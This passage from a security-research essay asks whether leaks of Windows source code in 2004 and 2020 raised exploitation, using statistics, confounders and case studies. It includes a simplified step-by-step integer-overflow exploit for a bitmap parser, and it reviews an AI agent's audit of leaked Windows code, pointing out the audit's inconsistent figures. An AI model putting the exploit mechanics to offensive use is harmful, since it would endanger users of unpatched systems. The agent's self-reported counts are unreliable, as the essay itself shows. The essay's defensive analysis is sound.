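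The leak may also affect the unleaked components. After Glasswing began, outside researchers who had worked only on the participating firms' code reported 57% fewer flaws there and about two and a half times as many in the code of other non-Chinese vendors. They seem to have moved away from code where they now had to compete with the firms' own AI-assisted searches. If attackers similarly moved from unleaked to leaked components, exploitation would fall in one group as it rose in the other, and the ratio would overstate the total harm. The ratio could also understate the harm, because attackers who read the leaked part of a product's source code learn something about the rest. Similar products from other vendors would be a sensible second comparison group.

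Even assigning vulnerabilities to the right company takes work. Mosk had to remove 3,036 CVEs from Microsoft's total because the database listed Windows as the platform on which someone else's faulty application ran. Component names in security notices are often vaguer than company names.

The software's owner could run a more precise test by comparing flaws in the leaked code with flaws in code written after the leak. The newer code can serve as a control, even within a leaked component, because nobody could have read it in the leak. If exploited flaws increased just as much in the newer code, the leak was probably not the cause. Outsiders generally can't run this test on closed software because they don't know when each flaw entered the code.

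None of this helps when all of a product's code leaks, because there is no unleaked code left to compare it with. It doesn't help much with hosted services either, because the catalogs rarely cover them.

### How large an increase would show up

Suppose attackers normally exploit 4 vulnerabilities a year in the leaked components. The count will vary by chance even if nothing changes. If the events are independent and the average is *m*, the Poisson distribution gives the probability of seeing exactly *k* in a year:

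```
P(k) = e^(−m) · m^k / k!
```

With *m* = 4, the probability of 8 or more is 5.1%, just above the usual 5% threshold for a surprising result, and the probability of 9 or more is 2.1%. One year's count therefore has to reach 9 to be surprising by that standard.

The next step is to ask how often a real increase would produce such a count.

| True yearly rate after the leak | Change | Chance of counting 9 or more |
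|---|---|---|
| 4 | None | 2% |
| 6 | Up by half | 15% |
| 8 | Doubled | 41% |
| 12 | Tripled | 84% |

Even if the leak doubled exploitation, a one-year study would miss the increase more often than not. It would miss a 50% increase, which would matter to any owner, about 85% of the time. Finding no increase is therefore only weak evidence that exploitation didn't rise.

This calculation makes a rise easier to detect because it treats the background rate of 4 as known. If 4 is only the count from the year before the leak, the count for the year after would have to reach 12 to be equally surprising in a direct comparison of the two years.

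Watching for longer makes an increase easier to detect. Over three years, the background would be 12 and the threshold 19, and a study would have a 44% chance of detecting a 50% increase and an 87% chance of detecting a doubling. But the effect would have to last all three years. That is plausible if nobody repairs the product, and less plausible if its owner reviews the leaked code and fixes the flaws they find. A longer period also allows more time for something other than the leak to change.

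Pooling several products is another way to get more events. Mosk pooled 13 of the world's biggest software producers, with about 6.5 exploited vulnerabilities a month, and even then could rule out a doubling of attacks but not a moderate change in either direction. Testing many leaks separately can produce false positives. If someone applied the one-year test to twenty leaks that had no effect, there would be about a one in three chance that at least one showed a "significant" rise.

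### Other explanations for the numbers

Patches are an obvious confounder because they can also increase exploitation. Attackers can compare a program before and after a patch to find out what the vendor fixed, then attack machines that haven't installed the patch. In Kenna Security's 2019 sample, sensors had detected exploitation of about 11% of the vulnerabilities before a patch was available, and about 45% by one month after it. If code leaks in the same week as a large batch of patches, analysts could easily blame the leak for attacks that followed from the patches. Comparing leaked with unleaked components helps if the patches covered both. It helps less if the vendor reacts to the leak by fixing the leaked components first, because attackers then have more fixes to study in those components.

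A product's age also affects how much it is exploited. Attackers have less reason to target an old product as its users leave, but its flaws stay open once support ends. Parts of the same product mostly age together, so comparing leaked files with unleaked ones accounts for much of this effect, unless the leaked files happen to be the oldest.

Publicity can greatly increase the number of reported flaws. *The Impact of a Major Security Event on an Open Source Project* (2020) counted vulnerabilities in OpenSSL, a free encryption library, before and after the 2014 discovery of Heartbleed, a flaw that exposed the memory of many web servers. Reports rose from about 4 a year to about 30 a year in 2014–2016, and the flaws were about as severe as before. Only 5 of the 91 vulnerabilities from those years were in code written after Heartbleed. From 2017 the rate fell back to about 7 a year, close to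 the average for the four years before Heartbleed.

OpenSSL's source code had always been public, so the old flaws came to light because more people looked for them, not because anyone gained new access. A leak also brings publicity, so a similar rise in reported flaws afterward would not show that access to the leaked code caused it. Counting only exploited vulnerabilities reduces this problem but doesn't remove it, because security firms watching a product closely will also notice more attacks on it.

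Other confounders can hide a real effect. If code circulates privately before it becomes public, as Windows code did, some attackers already have it during the "before" period. The baseline then includes some of the exploitation that the leaked code made possible, so the measured increase is too small.

An attacker who finds a good flaw in leaked code may also keep it secret and use it against a few chosen targets for years. The attack enters the catalogs only if a defender detects it, perhaps long after the study has ended. In the meantime, someone else may find the same flaw independently and get it fixed, and then nobody will connect it with the leak. The code's owner is better placed to look for hidden use, as Microsoft did after thieves copied its database of unfixed bugs.

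Researchers who report flaws also have reasons to hide how they found them. A researcher who found a flaw by reading stolen code can say that it came from testing the binary, and nobody can easily check. The official CVE record names a finder for fewer than half of all vulnerabilities. Mosk raised this to 73% by adding vendors' notices and other sources, but a name doesn't reveal the method. Some researchers are open about using leaked code. When code for Diebold's voting machines spread on the internet, researchers studied it and published the serious flaws they found, according to *Increased security through open source* (2008). Still, a lack of security notices that mention leaked code is very weak evidence that nobody used it. Reported flaws appear in the overall count however they were found, so the comparison of components can pick up the effect of a leak even when no finder admits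 to using the code.

### What published exploit code does to attacks

Leaks have not been measured directly, but two related bodies of research give some idea of how much attackers gain from information. One concerns exploit code and includes the two reports from Kenna, a company that sells software for deciding which vulnerabilities to fix first. Kenna supplied the data, and the Cyentia Institute, a research firm, analysed it.

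Volume 6 found evidence of exploitation for 473 of the more than 18,000 CVEs published in 2019, using six sources that included intrusion sensors, threat reports and malware analysis. It also found that sensors detected exploitation an average of 47 days earlier for vulnerabilities whose exploit code came out before the patch than for those whose code came out after it.

Help Net Security's *The effectiveness of vulnerability disclosure and exploit development* listed this as a 47-day head start for attackers, though it included the report's warning against that reading. Sensors often recognise an attack by its signature, a pattern that security firms have to write first. Published exploit code can make a signature easier to write. The attacks might therefore have started at the same time in both groups, with defenders noticing them sooner in one.

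Volume 7 tested whether better detection explained the shift, using a larger dataset in which the shift had grown to 98 days. That number depends on the length of the study, because the gap between the two groups keeps widening. If attacks had been going on unseen, detections should have jumped on the day a signature arrived. The first detection fell on that day for 17% of the vulnerabilities, but less than 0.2% of all recorded exploitation activity did. Signatures also tended to arrive later when exploit code came before the patch. Kenna Security therefore rejected better detection as the explanation.

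This is a good answer for the volume of attacks but a weaker one for the date of the first attack. For about one vulnerability in six, that date is the day the sensors were first able to recognise the exploit, so attacks could have started much earlier. Catalogs such as KEV rely on first sightings, and a study of a leak would have the same weakness.

Volume 7 also found that about a third of exploited vulnerabilities had public exploit code. These had nearly 15 times as much recorded activity as the others and affected six times as many organisations. For flaws that allow remote code execution, which lets an attacker run a program on someone else's machine over a network, the difference was almost 30 times.

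These multiples don't measure the effect of publishing the code, because researchers prefer to write exploits for flaws that are serious, easy to exploit and present in popular products, and attackers prefer the same flaws. The report compares vulnerabilities with and without exploit code but doesn't match them on those qualities. Mosk provides some evidence against such an effect. Relative to other large non-Chinese firms, the number of Glasswing vulnerabilities with public exploit code rose by about two thirds, but the number that attackers exploited did not detectably change. One possible reason is that attackers have limited time and choose only the most profitable flaws.

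Even if publishing an exploit brings attacks forward by three months, a source code leak should have a smaller effect per flaw, because attackers still have to find the flaws. However, a leak exposes far more code at once.

### What visible fixes save an attacker

The other body of work measures attackers' effort instead of attacks. *How Open Should Open Source Be?* (Barth, Li and colleagues, 2011) examines the Firefox browser, whose developers put security fixes into a public repository before users received them. An attacker who spotted such a fix could work out the flaw and use it until the next update. But the fixes were hard to spot, because the repository received about 39 changes a day and these included a security fix on only about one day in three.

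The study compared three ways of searching:

- **Following the bug number.** Many changes mentioned the number of the bug they fixed. If the public bug tracker refused to show that bug's page, the change was probably a security fix. Over 300 days of development, this trick exposed a fix on all but 40.
- **Ranking by machine learning.** Mozilla, which develops Firefox, had begun to obscure the descriptions. The researchers therefore ignored them and trained a standard classifier on the author of each change, the files involved, its size and its timing. The classifier learned only from fixes that Mozilla had already announced.
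- **Searching at random.** The attacker examined recent changes in no particular order.

Random search is less hopeless than it sounds. If *n* changes include *s* security fixes, an attacker examines on average

```
(n + 1) / (s + 1)
```

changes before reaching a fix. (This is a simpler form of the formula in the paper.) With one fix among 100 changes the answer is about 50, and with four fixes it is about 20.

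The researchers then added up how many extra days an attacker would have known about an unpatched flaw over roughly eight months. An attacker who examined one change a day would have gained 89 days with the ranking and 47 without it. At two changes a day, the figures were 148 and 82. An attacker searching at random had to examine three changes a day to match one ranked change a day, and seven to match two, which is roughly three times as much work. Above seven changes a day, the ranking no longer helped, because a patient attacker could find a fix without it.

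That saving is about the size of Anderson's estimate that closed source makes bugs 3 to 5 times harder to find, but it came only from using the information attached to each code change, since both attackers could read all of Firefox's source code. The experiment was a simulation, and it assumed that an attacker who looked at a security fix would recognise it. It did not measure how long it takes to turn a fix into an exploit, or whether anyone attacked Firefox users this way.

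Barth and colleagues recommended keeping security fixes in a private branch until their release, but discussing fixes in private can itself leave a trace. Developers of the Linux kernel, the core of the Linux operating system, normally discuss changes in public but handle security fixes within a small group. In *The Sound of Silence*, Ramsauer and Lohmann (2020) looked for changes that had appeared in the kernel's code with no earlier public discussion. Over the seven months before one release, this method pointed to security fixes between 2 and 179 days before the vulnerabilities became public.

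For a proprietary product, the value of such clues depends on how long the thief can keep reading the code. The Firefox attacker benefited from a constant supply of new fixes. A stolen copy of a repository includes fixes that had not reached customers by the day of the theft, but no later ones. An intruder who remains inside the company, as F5's did, can see new fixes as developers add them and exploit the flaws before customers have the patches.

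## The Windows 2000 and NT 4.0 leak of 2004

### What leaked and where it came from

Microsoft confirmed on Thursday, 12 February 2004, that the Windows code circulating online was genuine. Malicious hackers had been sharing it since early that week, as Fisher reported in *Experts Ponder Fallout From Windows Code Theft* (2004).

The leak had two parts. One held 30,915 files from Windows 2000 Service Pack 1, dated 25 July 2000. *Windows Source Leak Traces Back to Mainsoft* (eWeek, 2004) describes them as a subset of the source code that did not compile into a usable version of Windows. The other part came from Windows NT 4.0 Service Pack 3 and seems to have been far more complete. *Source code leak linked to Microsoft partner* (Fontana, 2004) reports more than 27,000 files. According to *Mainsoft Eyed as Windows Source Code Leak*, Russ Cooper, editor of the NTBugtraq mailing list, said it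 covered all of NT 4.0 Server except the web server. Fisher's description of the leak as a "tiny fraction" of the code therefore fits the Windows 2000 part better. That part mattered more to anyone looking for flaws, because it was newer and Microsoft had built Windows XP and Server 2003 on Windows 2000.

The Windows 2000 files contained a clue to their origin. Someone had left a core dump, a file in which Linux can save a program's memory when the program crashes, in a folder of security code. On 13 February, bladi extracted the readable text from it (*Windows2000 who relase the code?*, 2004). A text editor had crashed while its user was working on a file called nlmain.c. The saved memory included the user's login name, an email address at Mainsoft and the name of the working folder, win2k_sp1.

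Mainsoft was a software company in San Jose that had licensed Windows source code from Microsoft since 1994. It used the code in MainWin, a product for converting Windows applications to run on Unix. In March 2000 the licence was extended to cover Windows 2000, and Microsoft then hired Mainsoft to produce Unix versions of Internet Explorer and Windows Media Player. That work would explain why the leak included browser code.

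Nobody established publicly how the files left Mainsoft. Chris Wysopal of the security firm @stake thought that an intruder had probably broken into a poorly protected machine, since faking the evidence would have taken a lot of effort. Mainsoft's chairman promised to cooperate with the investigation but offered no explanation. The core dump also does not show how the NT 4.0 code got out.

The core dump complicates any before-and-after comparison. It was dated 3 August 2001, so if that date is right, the copy left Mainsoft within the following two and a half years, and a few people may have had the code long before February 2004. By one estimate at the time, Microsoft's official programmes also gave more than 650,000 developers some access to its source code, though not necessarily to these files. Unlike the people who downloaded the leak, those developers had signed licences.

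### The bitmap flaw

On 15 February the alert service SecurityTracker published a flaw in Internet Explorer 5, along with an image file that demonstrated it. The anonymous finder claimed to have discovered it by reading the leaked code, and named the faulty file as `imgbmp.cxx`, which handled bitmap images. eWeek's *First Fallout from Code Leak Hits the Web* (2004) quotes the finder, who was disappointed that Internet Explorer 6 was safe: "My Warhol worm will have to wait a bit". A Warhol worm is a self-spreading program that can infect most vulnerable machines on the internet within about 15 minutes.

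The alert called the flaw an integer overflow, which happens when a number is too large for the space a program has given it. A bitmap file begins with a header, a short block of numbers describing the image. Suppose that one of these numbers tells the browser how many bytes to skip before the picture starts, and that the browser reads the skipped bytes into a temporary space of 1,024 bytes. In this simplified example, an attack would work as follows:

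1. The attacker sets the number to 4,294,967,295, the largest that fits in 32 bits.
2. The browser stores it in a variable that can also hold negative numbers. Such a variable goes no higher than 2,147,483,647, so the same 32 bits now mean −1.
3. A safety check catches any number above 1,024, but −1 passes.
4. The routine that reads the file treats the same bits as a positive number again and tries to read about four billion bytes.
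5. The file's contents run past the end of the temporary space and overwrite the memory next to it. That memory includes the address of the instructions that the processor should run next. The attacker chose the bytes, so the processor can end up running instructions hidden in the image.

A victim would only have to open a web page containing the picture. But a flaw that could in theory run an attacker's code does not always do so. Larholm (2004), who worked at the security firm PivX, confirmed in *RE*, a reply on the Bugtraq mailing list, that the posted image crashed three versions of Internet Explorer 5.01, but did not report that it ran any code.

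Microsoft replied the next day that it already knew about the flaw. It said its staff had found the flaw and fixed it in Internet Explorer 6 Service Pack 1, released on 30 August 2002. The leaked files were two years older than that release, so they still had the flaw. The finder reported that version 6 was safe, but Microsoft attributed the fix to the service pack and advised customers to install it. The first release of version 6 may therefore also have been vulnerable.

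The reply was probably accurate, but it did little to help people who still used the old browser. Larholm pointed out that Microsoft supported Internet Explorer 5.01 Service Pack 2 on Windows 2000 Service Pack 2 until 30 June 2004, and on that combination the image produced a blue screen. More than 25% of web users still used versions 5 and 5.5, according to figures in BetaNews' *First Exploit Surfaces from Leaked Windows Code*. They could upgrade for free, but the SecurityTracker alert listed no fix for the version they had.

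So Microsoft had known about a serious flaw for more than 17 months and fixed it only in a newer version of the browser. During that time, secrecy helped protect users of the older version, much as Allchin's 2002 testimony had implied. The leak removed that protection within days.

This case is the clearest evidence from 2004 that leaked code helped someone find a usable flaw. The finder needed a few days with the source code, and Larholm's test and the named file make the finder's story credible. Someone holding the open-book view can answer that the source code wasn't necessary, because an attacker could have compared the binaries of version 5 and version 6 Service Pack 1 and looked for repairs. That would work in principle, but two major versions of a browser differ in thousands of places, and only a few of the differences are security fixes.

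The bitmap flaw is weaker evidence that the leak exposed anything new, because Microsoft already knew about it. Cooper had predicted that searching more than 55,000 source files for new flaws would be "a very unfulfilling task", because so many people had already examined the binaries. Microsoft told BetaNews that the leak gave attackers "limited incremental ability to find new or unknown security issues". The bitmap flaw did not contradict these assessments, although users of version 5 were still vulnerable to it. Microsoft also said it was reviewing the leaked code for weaknesses, which is the remedy Anderson's model suggests.

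### Claims of hidden finds

By the middle of March, some experts were more worried. Fisher (2004), in *Leaked Code Still Could Bear Malicious Fruit*, reported that malicious hackers had found several previously unknown flaws in the leaked code and planned to keep them for private use. If so, the publicly known bitmap flaw was only part of the damage.

Two people provided most of the support for this. Ken Dunham of iDefense, who had predicted trouble on the first day, said he knew of vulnerabilities that people had discovered because of the leak. Larholm said a few flaws based on the leaked code had become public and estimated that most of the rest would stay in "private weapon arsenals". Other experts, unnamed in the article, described a lot of talk about such finds on bulletin boards and in chat channels.

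This evidence is thin. The article does not identify any hidden flaw or anyone attacked with one. Hackers exaggerate in chat rooms, and both named experts worked for companies that benefited from worried customers. Larholm's message about the bitmap flaw ended with an advertisement for PivX's protection software. His estimate is also very hard to disprove, because a flaw that attackers successfully hide leaves no public record.

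The claim was still plausible. Many legitimate researchers stayed away from the files, partly because they feared legal trouble with Microsoft. Malicious hackers went through the files at once, but Larholm said they kept quiet because they knew Microsoft was pursuing anyone who claimed to have a copy. The legal warnings may have given people who read the code a reason to keep what they found secret.

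No confirmed victim appears in any of these accounts. When Microsoft acknowledged the leak, it said it knew of no impact on customers, but that was before the bitmap exploit appeared. People were already finding severe vulnerabilities in Windows without the source code, as Wysopal noted at the time, so an attack using a new flaw would not have pointed to the leak. The anonymous finder had named the source file voluntarily, but an attacker had no reason to do so.

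### An AI agent's audit in 2026

The files stayed in circulation, and in May 2026 an AI agent called Twinkle, which works for the security researcher Matt Suiche, published an audit of the Windows 2000 code on his blog. The audit covered selected parts, including the kernel, the login system and the code behind Internet Explorer. Twinkle (2026) reported 45 candidate flaws. Eleven had a confidence of at least 8 out of 10 and a concrete route of attack, and four matched vulnerabilities that already had CVE numbers.

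| CVE | Patched | Years after release | Part of Windows | Flaw in the leaked code, by Twinkle's account |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CVE-2006-5583 | December 2006 | 6 | SNMP service, for monitoring machines over a network | No proper limit on a length sent by another machine |
| CVE-2013-3196 | August 2013 | 13 | NTVDM, for running old DOS programs | No limit on a number supplied by an ordinary program |
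| CVE-2023-21746 | January 2023 | 23 | NTLM, a login protocol | A shortcut meant for use within one machine also worked from outside |
| CVE-2025-24993 | March 2025 | 25 | NTFS, the file system | No check on a length read from the disk |

The 2006 flaw best illustrates what source code adds to the binary. In a comment initialled "ft" and dated 2 March 1998, the developer noted removing a check on the maximum length. According to Twinkle, a single network message could then corrupt the service's memory before the sender supplied a password. Compilation discards comments, so the binary contained no sign that the check had ever existed. Anyone who downloaded the leak could have read the comment for almost three years before Microsoft released the patch.

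The 2013 flaw, by contrast, shows that part of the source code can be less useful than the whole program in binary form. Whether an attacker could exploit the flaw depended on a definition in a file that was not part of the leak, so Twinkle could not settle the question from the source code. By Twinkle's account, the researchers who found the flaw had worked on the running binary.

The 2025 flaw had the most serious consequences. Attackers were using it before Microsoft had a patch, and CISA added it to the KEV catalog within days. If Twinkle has matched the code correctly, the mistake had been visible in the leaked files for 21 years, which makes it the closest thing here to a link between the leak and real victims. But the attackers could also have found the flaw in the binary, and Twinkle offers no evidence that they looked at the leaked code.

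The audit also does not show that the leak helped the people who reported these flaws. Twinkle credits outside researchers with all four discoveries and does not claim that any of them used the leaked files. It describes its own work as retrospective, since it read the code alongside 25 years of published vulnerability reports and looked for matches. A mistake is much easier to find when the reader knows which function Microsoft later repaired, so the four matches cannot show how many flaws a reader in 2004 would have found. New flaws confirmed by Microsoft would be much better evidence. Twinkle does report seven other confirmed flaws with no CVE, but it withholds the details and has not checked whether they still exist in current versions of Windows.

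The audit is also a self-report, and its numbers disagree:

- It gives the total of related CVEs as 24 near the beginning and 22 near the end. The lower figure appears to leave out two that came from different source code. One of the 24 is a flaw in Linux software.
- It places the four matches among the 11 findings that scored at least 8 out of 10, but elsewhere gives scores of 6 for findings behind three of them.
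- The four matches correspond to six findings, yet the audit subtracts four from 11 to arrive at seven unexplained flaws.
- It says that 34 candidates turned out to be false alarms, unused code or unreachable errors. The categories it lists add up to only 21.
- It dismisses one finding as a false alarm in a table, while the text appears to match the same finding to a real vulnerability patched in July 2025.

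Twinkle also mistakenly suggests that defenders could search the binary for the developer's comment, which would not be there. The post names no outside reviewer, so the four matches depend on Twinkle's own comparison of the code with the published reports.

Twinkle concludes from the four matches that Windows kernel flaws typically last for decades. Four cases can't establish that, and these four are an unusual selection, because flaws Microsoft fixed before 2000 were not in the files and flaws nobody has reported could not produce a match. If the cases are right, they do suggest that some leaked code stays relevant for a very long time. An attacker reading the Windows 2000 files in 2024 could still have learned about a flaw in the current version of Windows.

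The same cases fit poorly with the map view. Dunham expected the leak to make flaws much easier to discover, but the flaw in the login protocol went unpatched for almost 19 years after the leak, and the one in the file system for 21. Either few capable people were reading those files closely, or someone noticed the flaws and kept quiet, and the audit doesn't show which.

### The Windows Research Kernel

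Twinkle cites another case as proof that reading Microsoft's code can uncover new flaws. It says a researcher known as R00tkitSMM discovered CVE-2016-0040 and a related vulnerability by studying the "leaked" Windows Research Kernel, a version of the Windows Server 2003 kernel that was separate from the 2004 leak.

Microsoft had released that code on purpose. Schmidt and Schöbel, in *Windows Research Kernel @ HPI*, a blog about their teaching at a German university institute, say that Microsoft released it to university faculties in summer 2006. Microsoft's *Windows Academic Program announced* describes it as a teaching and research kit available through an academic subscription. Ionescu, a student who wrote about the plan shortly before the release, said the code was about half a million lines long and that the licence would let people modify it, print excerpts in books and discuss it in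 public forums, as long as the use was non-commercial or educational.

The code later got out of the universities, and by 2018 it was easy to find on GitHub, according to *Windows Research Kernel Part 1* (Furmanek, 2018). It is therefore more accurate to call it licensed code that spread beyond its licensees than a leak of secret code. It is unclear whether R00tkitSMM had a licensed copy.

The claim that R00tkitSMM found the flaw by reading this code also depends on Twinkle's account. It is plausible, because the kit's documentation, Microsoft's *Windows Research Kernel Source Code*, lists a folder for the component that contained the flaw. *Tales from the MSRC* (2017), Microsoft's account of the events, does not mention the Research Kernel. On 19 October 2015 R00tkitSMM tweeted a screenshot of a Windows crash, with a few processor instructions partly visible. Microsoft's engineers searched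 their kernel binaries for the same sequence and found a likely match about an hour later. They then compared it with crash reports from customers, read the code and reproduced the crash the next morning. R00tkitSMM reported the flaw on 25 October, after Microsoft had begun working on a fix.

The engineers had the source code and the customers' crash reports, so their speed is weak evidence of what an outsider could do. But they started with only a picture of a few instructions and used the binary to find the right place. That small clue was very useful to skilled people who already had the program.

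The flaw was in a function that accepted a list of items from another program. If the list was empty, the function still used the first entry, which contained whatever was left in memory. It then wrote to an address taken from those leftovers, so an attacker who controlled them could take over the machine. The attacker had to be logged on already, so the flaw could only extend an existing intrusion. Microsoft's security bulletin (2016) listed Windows Vista, Windows 7 and two versions of Windows Server 2008 as affected, but not Windows 8.1 or Windows 10. If R00tkitSMM did start from the Research Kernel, source code from Server 2003 exposed a flaw in products that Microsoft released years later.

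The Research Kernel also shows how outside readers can help when an owner gives them access. Schmidt and Schöbel published an article about a performance problem in how Windows handled timers. Two years later, a Microsoft kernel developer remembered the article and told one of them that Windows 7 had fixed the problem. Schmidt and Schöbel could discuss the code openly because they had permission to read it.

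Microsoft knew of no attacks using CVE-2016-0040 when it released the patch in February 2016, but CISA now lists the flaw as exploited. CISA added it more than five years after the patch, so the listing does not show when the attacks began. By then, attackers could have learned of the flaw from the patch or from R00tkitSMM's published description. The database entry *CVE-2016-0040* shows that ready-made exploit code for Windows 7 is also available, so they did not need to read the kernel's source code.

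## The Windows XP and Server 2003 leak of 2020

### What the torrent contained

On 24 September 2020 someone using the name billgates3 posted a torrent (a set of files that downloaders share with one another) on the anonymous forum 4chan. Tom's Hardware reports that the thread stayed open for only four hours, but the files had spread widely by then.

Much of the 42.9 GB torrent was old. *Source Code of Windows XP, Server 2003 leaked* (Paganini, 2020) lists MS-DOS, Windows NT 3.5 and 4.0, Windows 2000 and several editions for small devices among its contents. The code for NT 3.5 and for Microsoft's first Xbox console had already leaked that May, according to Windows Central's *Alleged Windows XP source code leaked, spread on 4chan* (2020). The security firm Binary Defense judged the whole torrent to be a collection of earlier breaches. The most important part was the source code of Windows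 XP and Windows Server 2003, which had not been widely available before. DSOGaming's *Windows XP and Windows Server 2003 OS source code has allegedly leaked* reports that this code also circulated separately in a 2.9 GB archive. The XP code came from Service Pack 1, a 2002 update.

Microsoft said only that it was investigating. The best evidence that the code was genuine came from NTDEV, an IT technician who compiled it within a week. NTDEV told Cimpanu, in *Windows XP leak confirmed after user compiles the leaked code*, that the kernel compiled easily and that the resulting programs seemed identical to the ones Microsoft had sold. The leaked XP code lacked many drivers and the login program. The Server 2003 code was more complete, and NTDEV got a workable installation after substituting the missing files. Microsoft then used a copyright claim to have NTDEV's videos taken down, according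 to Windows Central's *Windows XP leaked code compiled into working OS to prove authenticity*.

A bug hunter who can compile the code can add checks that report memory errors as they happen. The Windows 2000 files that leaked in 2004 did not compile into a usable system, so if source code gives attackers a large advantage, the 2020 leak should have shown it more clearly than the 2004 leak.

### How secret the code had been

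The leaker claimed to have spent two months assembling the collection and said that hackers had passed the XP code around privately for years. Neowin's *Windows XP source code has allegedly leaked online* and other reports repeated this without offering independent evidence. Someone who publishes stolen code has a reason to say that others already had it, since that makes the publication look less harmful. AskWoody's *No good deed goes unpunished* mentions years of rumours, which is slightly better evidence because it doesn't depend on the leaker.

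In a message quoted in Bugtraq's *W2K source "leaked"?* (2004), Thor Larholm of PivX recalled an even older rumour: Wired News had reported a leak of XP's source code in 2000, when the system was still in development, but never confirmed it. Even if that report was right, it concerned a different version, because the Service Pack 1 code did not exist until 2002.

Other Windows code circulated before it became public. Fortune (2017) reports that when Windows 10 code appeared online in 2017, much of it had already left Microsoft in packages for partners and customers. The Windows Research Kernel, which Microsoft gave to universities, contained a version of the Server 2003 kernel and was easy to find on GitHub by 2018. So outsiders could read an important part of Server 2003 at least two years before the torrent appeared.

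As with the 2004 leak, this makes the date of publication a poor starting point for a before-and-after comparison.

### Why people expected attacks

Microsoft had ended support for XP in 2014 and for Server 2003 in 2015. It made rare exceptions, such as a 2017 patch for the flaw that the WannaCry ransomware exploited. POSReady 2009, an edition of XP for shop tills, was supported until 2019, according to Vumetric's *Microsoft claims to love open source* (2020). By the time of the leak, anyone who found a new flaw in XP could expect it to stay unpatched.

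About 1% of PCs still ran XP. Trend Micro's *Windows XP Source Code Leaked… So What?* (2020) gives 0.82%, while Windows Central cites 1.26%. Windows Central's figure covers only PCs that generate web traffic, so it would miss a hospital scanner that never visits a website.

Trend Micro was more worried about such specialised machines. Its contacts estimated that about 25% of cash machines still ran XP, which Trend Micro put at more than 750,000 machines worldwide. The estimate is probably too high, because the same article says that the end of support for Windows 7 affected 85% of the more than 3.5 million cash machines that used Microsoft systems. If those 85% were running Windows 7, no more than 15% could have been running XP.

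The hospital figures have a firmer basis because they come from networks that Palo Alto Networks monitored. Its Unit 42 team found XP or Server 2003 on 21% of X-ray machines, 20% of ultrasound machines and 14% of medical printers. Owners were also slow to replace old systems. Of the connected devices running unsupported versions of Windows, 72% had first appeared in the firm's monitoring more than three months earlier. Graham Cluley's *The Windows XP and Windows Server 2003 source code leaks online* notes that the British government confirmed in 2019 that 2,300 National Health Service computers still ran XP.

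Unit 42's percentages don't show how many of these machines an attacker could reach from the internet. In its example, a CT scanner running XP sat on a separate part of a hospital network with other medical equipment, so an attacker would first have to get into that part.

Supported versions of Windows were a much bigger target. They shared some code with XP, though outsiders could not tell how much. Dustin Childs of Trend Micro's Zero Day Initiative, which buys vulnerabilities from researchers and reports them to vendors, thought exploit developers were probably already searching the leak for flaws that also affected modern systems. He added that going from XP to newer versions was "not a 1-to-1 translation", because the newer versions had extra defences.

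### What followed

A limited web search found no attack that anyone has tied to the 2020 leak, no CVE credited to someone who had read the leaked XP or Server 2003 code, and no incident report that lists the leak as a cause. The search did not include a full check of the KEV catalog, so it may have missed some candidates.

Three catalogued or exploited flaws look relevant at first:

- **CVE-2025-24993**, the exploited file system flaw that Twinkle (2026), in *From Y2K to Patch Tuesday 2025*, matched to the leaked Windows 2000 code. Attackers could already read the faulty code in the 2004 leak, so they did not need the 2020 torrent.
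- **CVE-2016-0040**, the kernel flaw that R00tkitSMM reported. Microsoft patched it more than four years before the leak, and CISA's later listing does not date the attacks.
- **CVE-2023-21674**, in the way Windows programs exchange messages. Researchers at the security firm Avast caught attackers using it. Twinkle connects it with the Windows 2000 code only loosely, through an operation that also appeared in one of its own false alarms. By that standard, a very large number of Windows flaws would have some connection to leaked code.

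Counting XP's new CVEs would not settle the matter either. The newest ones listed in stack.watch's *Microsoft Windows XP*, a third-party tracker, date from December 2019, nine months before the leak. CVE records seem to have largely stopped listing XP once it was out of support, even when it shared a flaw with newer versions. The count could therefore stay at zero even if attackers kept finding new XP flaws.

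A count of CVEs can miss a serious new flaw, as happened with Microsoft's Telnet server, an old program for controlling a machine over a network. In 2025 a security group published a program that could log in to the server without a password on every version from Windows 2000 to Server 2008 R2, including XP and Server 2003. The flaw had no CVE number at the time, according to Ampcus Cyber's *Zero-Click NTLM Authentication Bypass in Telnet Servers*, and Microsoft had no patch. The practical danger was small because Windows does not normally switch this server on, as BornCity's *Confusion about 0-Click-NTLM Authentication Bypass (Telnet) in Windows* notes. Neither account connects the discovery with leaked source code.

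### Attackers had easier flaws to use

As The Hacker News (2020) argued, XP machines probably already had many unpatched flaws, and Microsoft's updates kept revealing more. When Microsoft fixed old code in a supported version of Windows, attackers could use the patch to find the flaw and then try it on XP, which would usually never get the fix. By September 2020, attackers had been able to do this for more than six years.

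Tom's Hardware made the same prediction, but because it thought XP had too few users left for criminals to invest in new exploits. That is convincing for home computers but less so for hospitals, which ransomware gangs do attack. But a gang that wants to get into a hospital's scanner can probably use a published flaw instead of a new one.

Cash machine thieves didn't necessarily need a Windows flaw. Trend Micro describes a campaign from the summer of 2020 in which thieves connected their own device to a cash machine and used it to send the machine commands to pay out money. The device may have contained parts of the software made by Diebold, the cash machine manufacturer. Diebold's code was probably more useful to these thieves than Microsoft's.

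This is the most convincing explanation for the lack of new attacks on XP itself, and it is compatible with the map view. The source code might make new flaws much easier to find, but attackers who already have enough old ones have little reason to look. The lack of attacks on a neglected product is therefore weak evidence of what would happen if the code of a well-maintained product leaked.

It also doesn't explain why no attack on supported Windows has been traced to the leak. Those systems receive patches every month, and a new zero-day for them is valuable.

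### Capable groups already had the code

If the leaker's story is true, the most skilled attackers may have finished searching the XP code long before 2020. Some governments also had lawful access to Windows source code. The torrent would then have given the code mainly to people less able to use it.

The explanation's main weakness is that the claim about XP rests on an anonymous leaker and some rumours. The explanation also has to account for the new readers. Cimpanu wrote of "millions" of downloads, without giving a source. Most of those people were probably curious rather than skilled, but some must have been competent bug hunters who had never seen the code.

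Perhaps capable attackers didn't need the source code. Sophos' *We saw it in a tweet. How about you?* argues that experienced bug hunters manage without it, as the number of flaws patched each month in closed products shows. This is the open-book view, and it would apply even if nobody had seen the XP code before the leak. We can't use a lack of new attacks after 2020 to distinguish this view from the possibility that capable attackers had already seen the code, because in both cases they would have gained little from the torrent.

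### Windows had changed

Code from 2002 is less useful for attacking a system from 2020 if the vendor has rewritten the code or made its flaws harder to exploit. Microsoft did both with Windows. It also removed the component for running old DOS programs from 64-bit versions, so attackers can't exploit flaws in that component there.

The effect of hardening is easier to see with a stack overflow, in which an attacker's data overwrites the address of the next instructions, as in the bitmap example from 2004. Sophos says that before XP's Service Pack 3, almost any such flaw in a widely used Windows program was enough to produce an exploit. Two later defences interfere with this:

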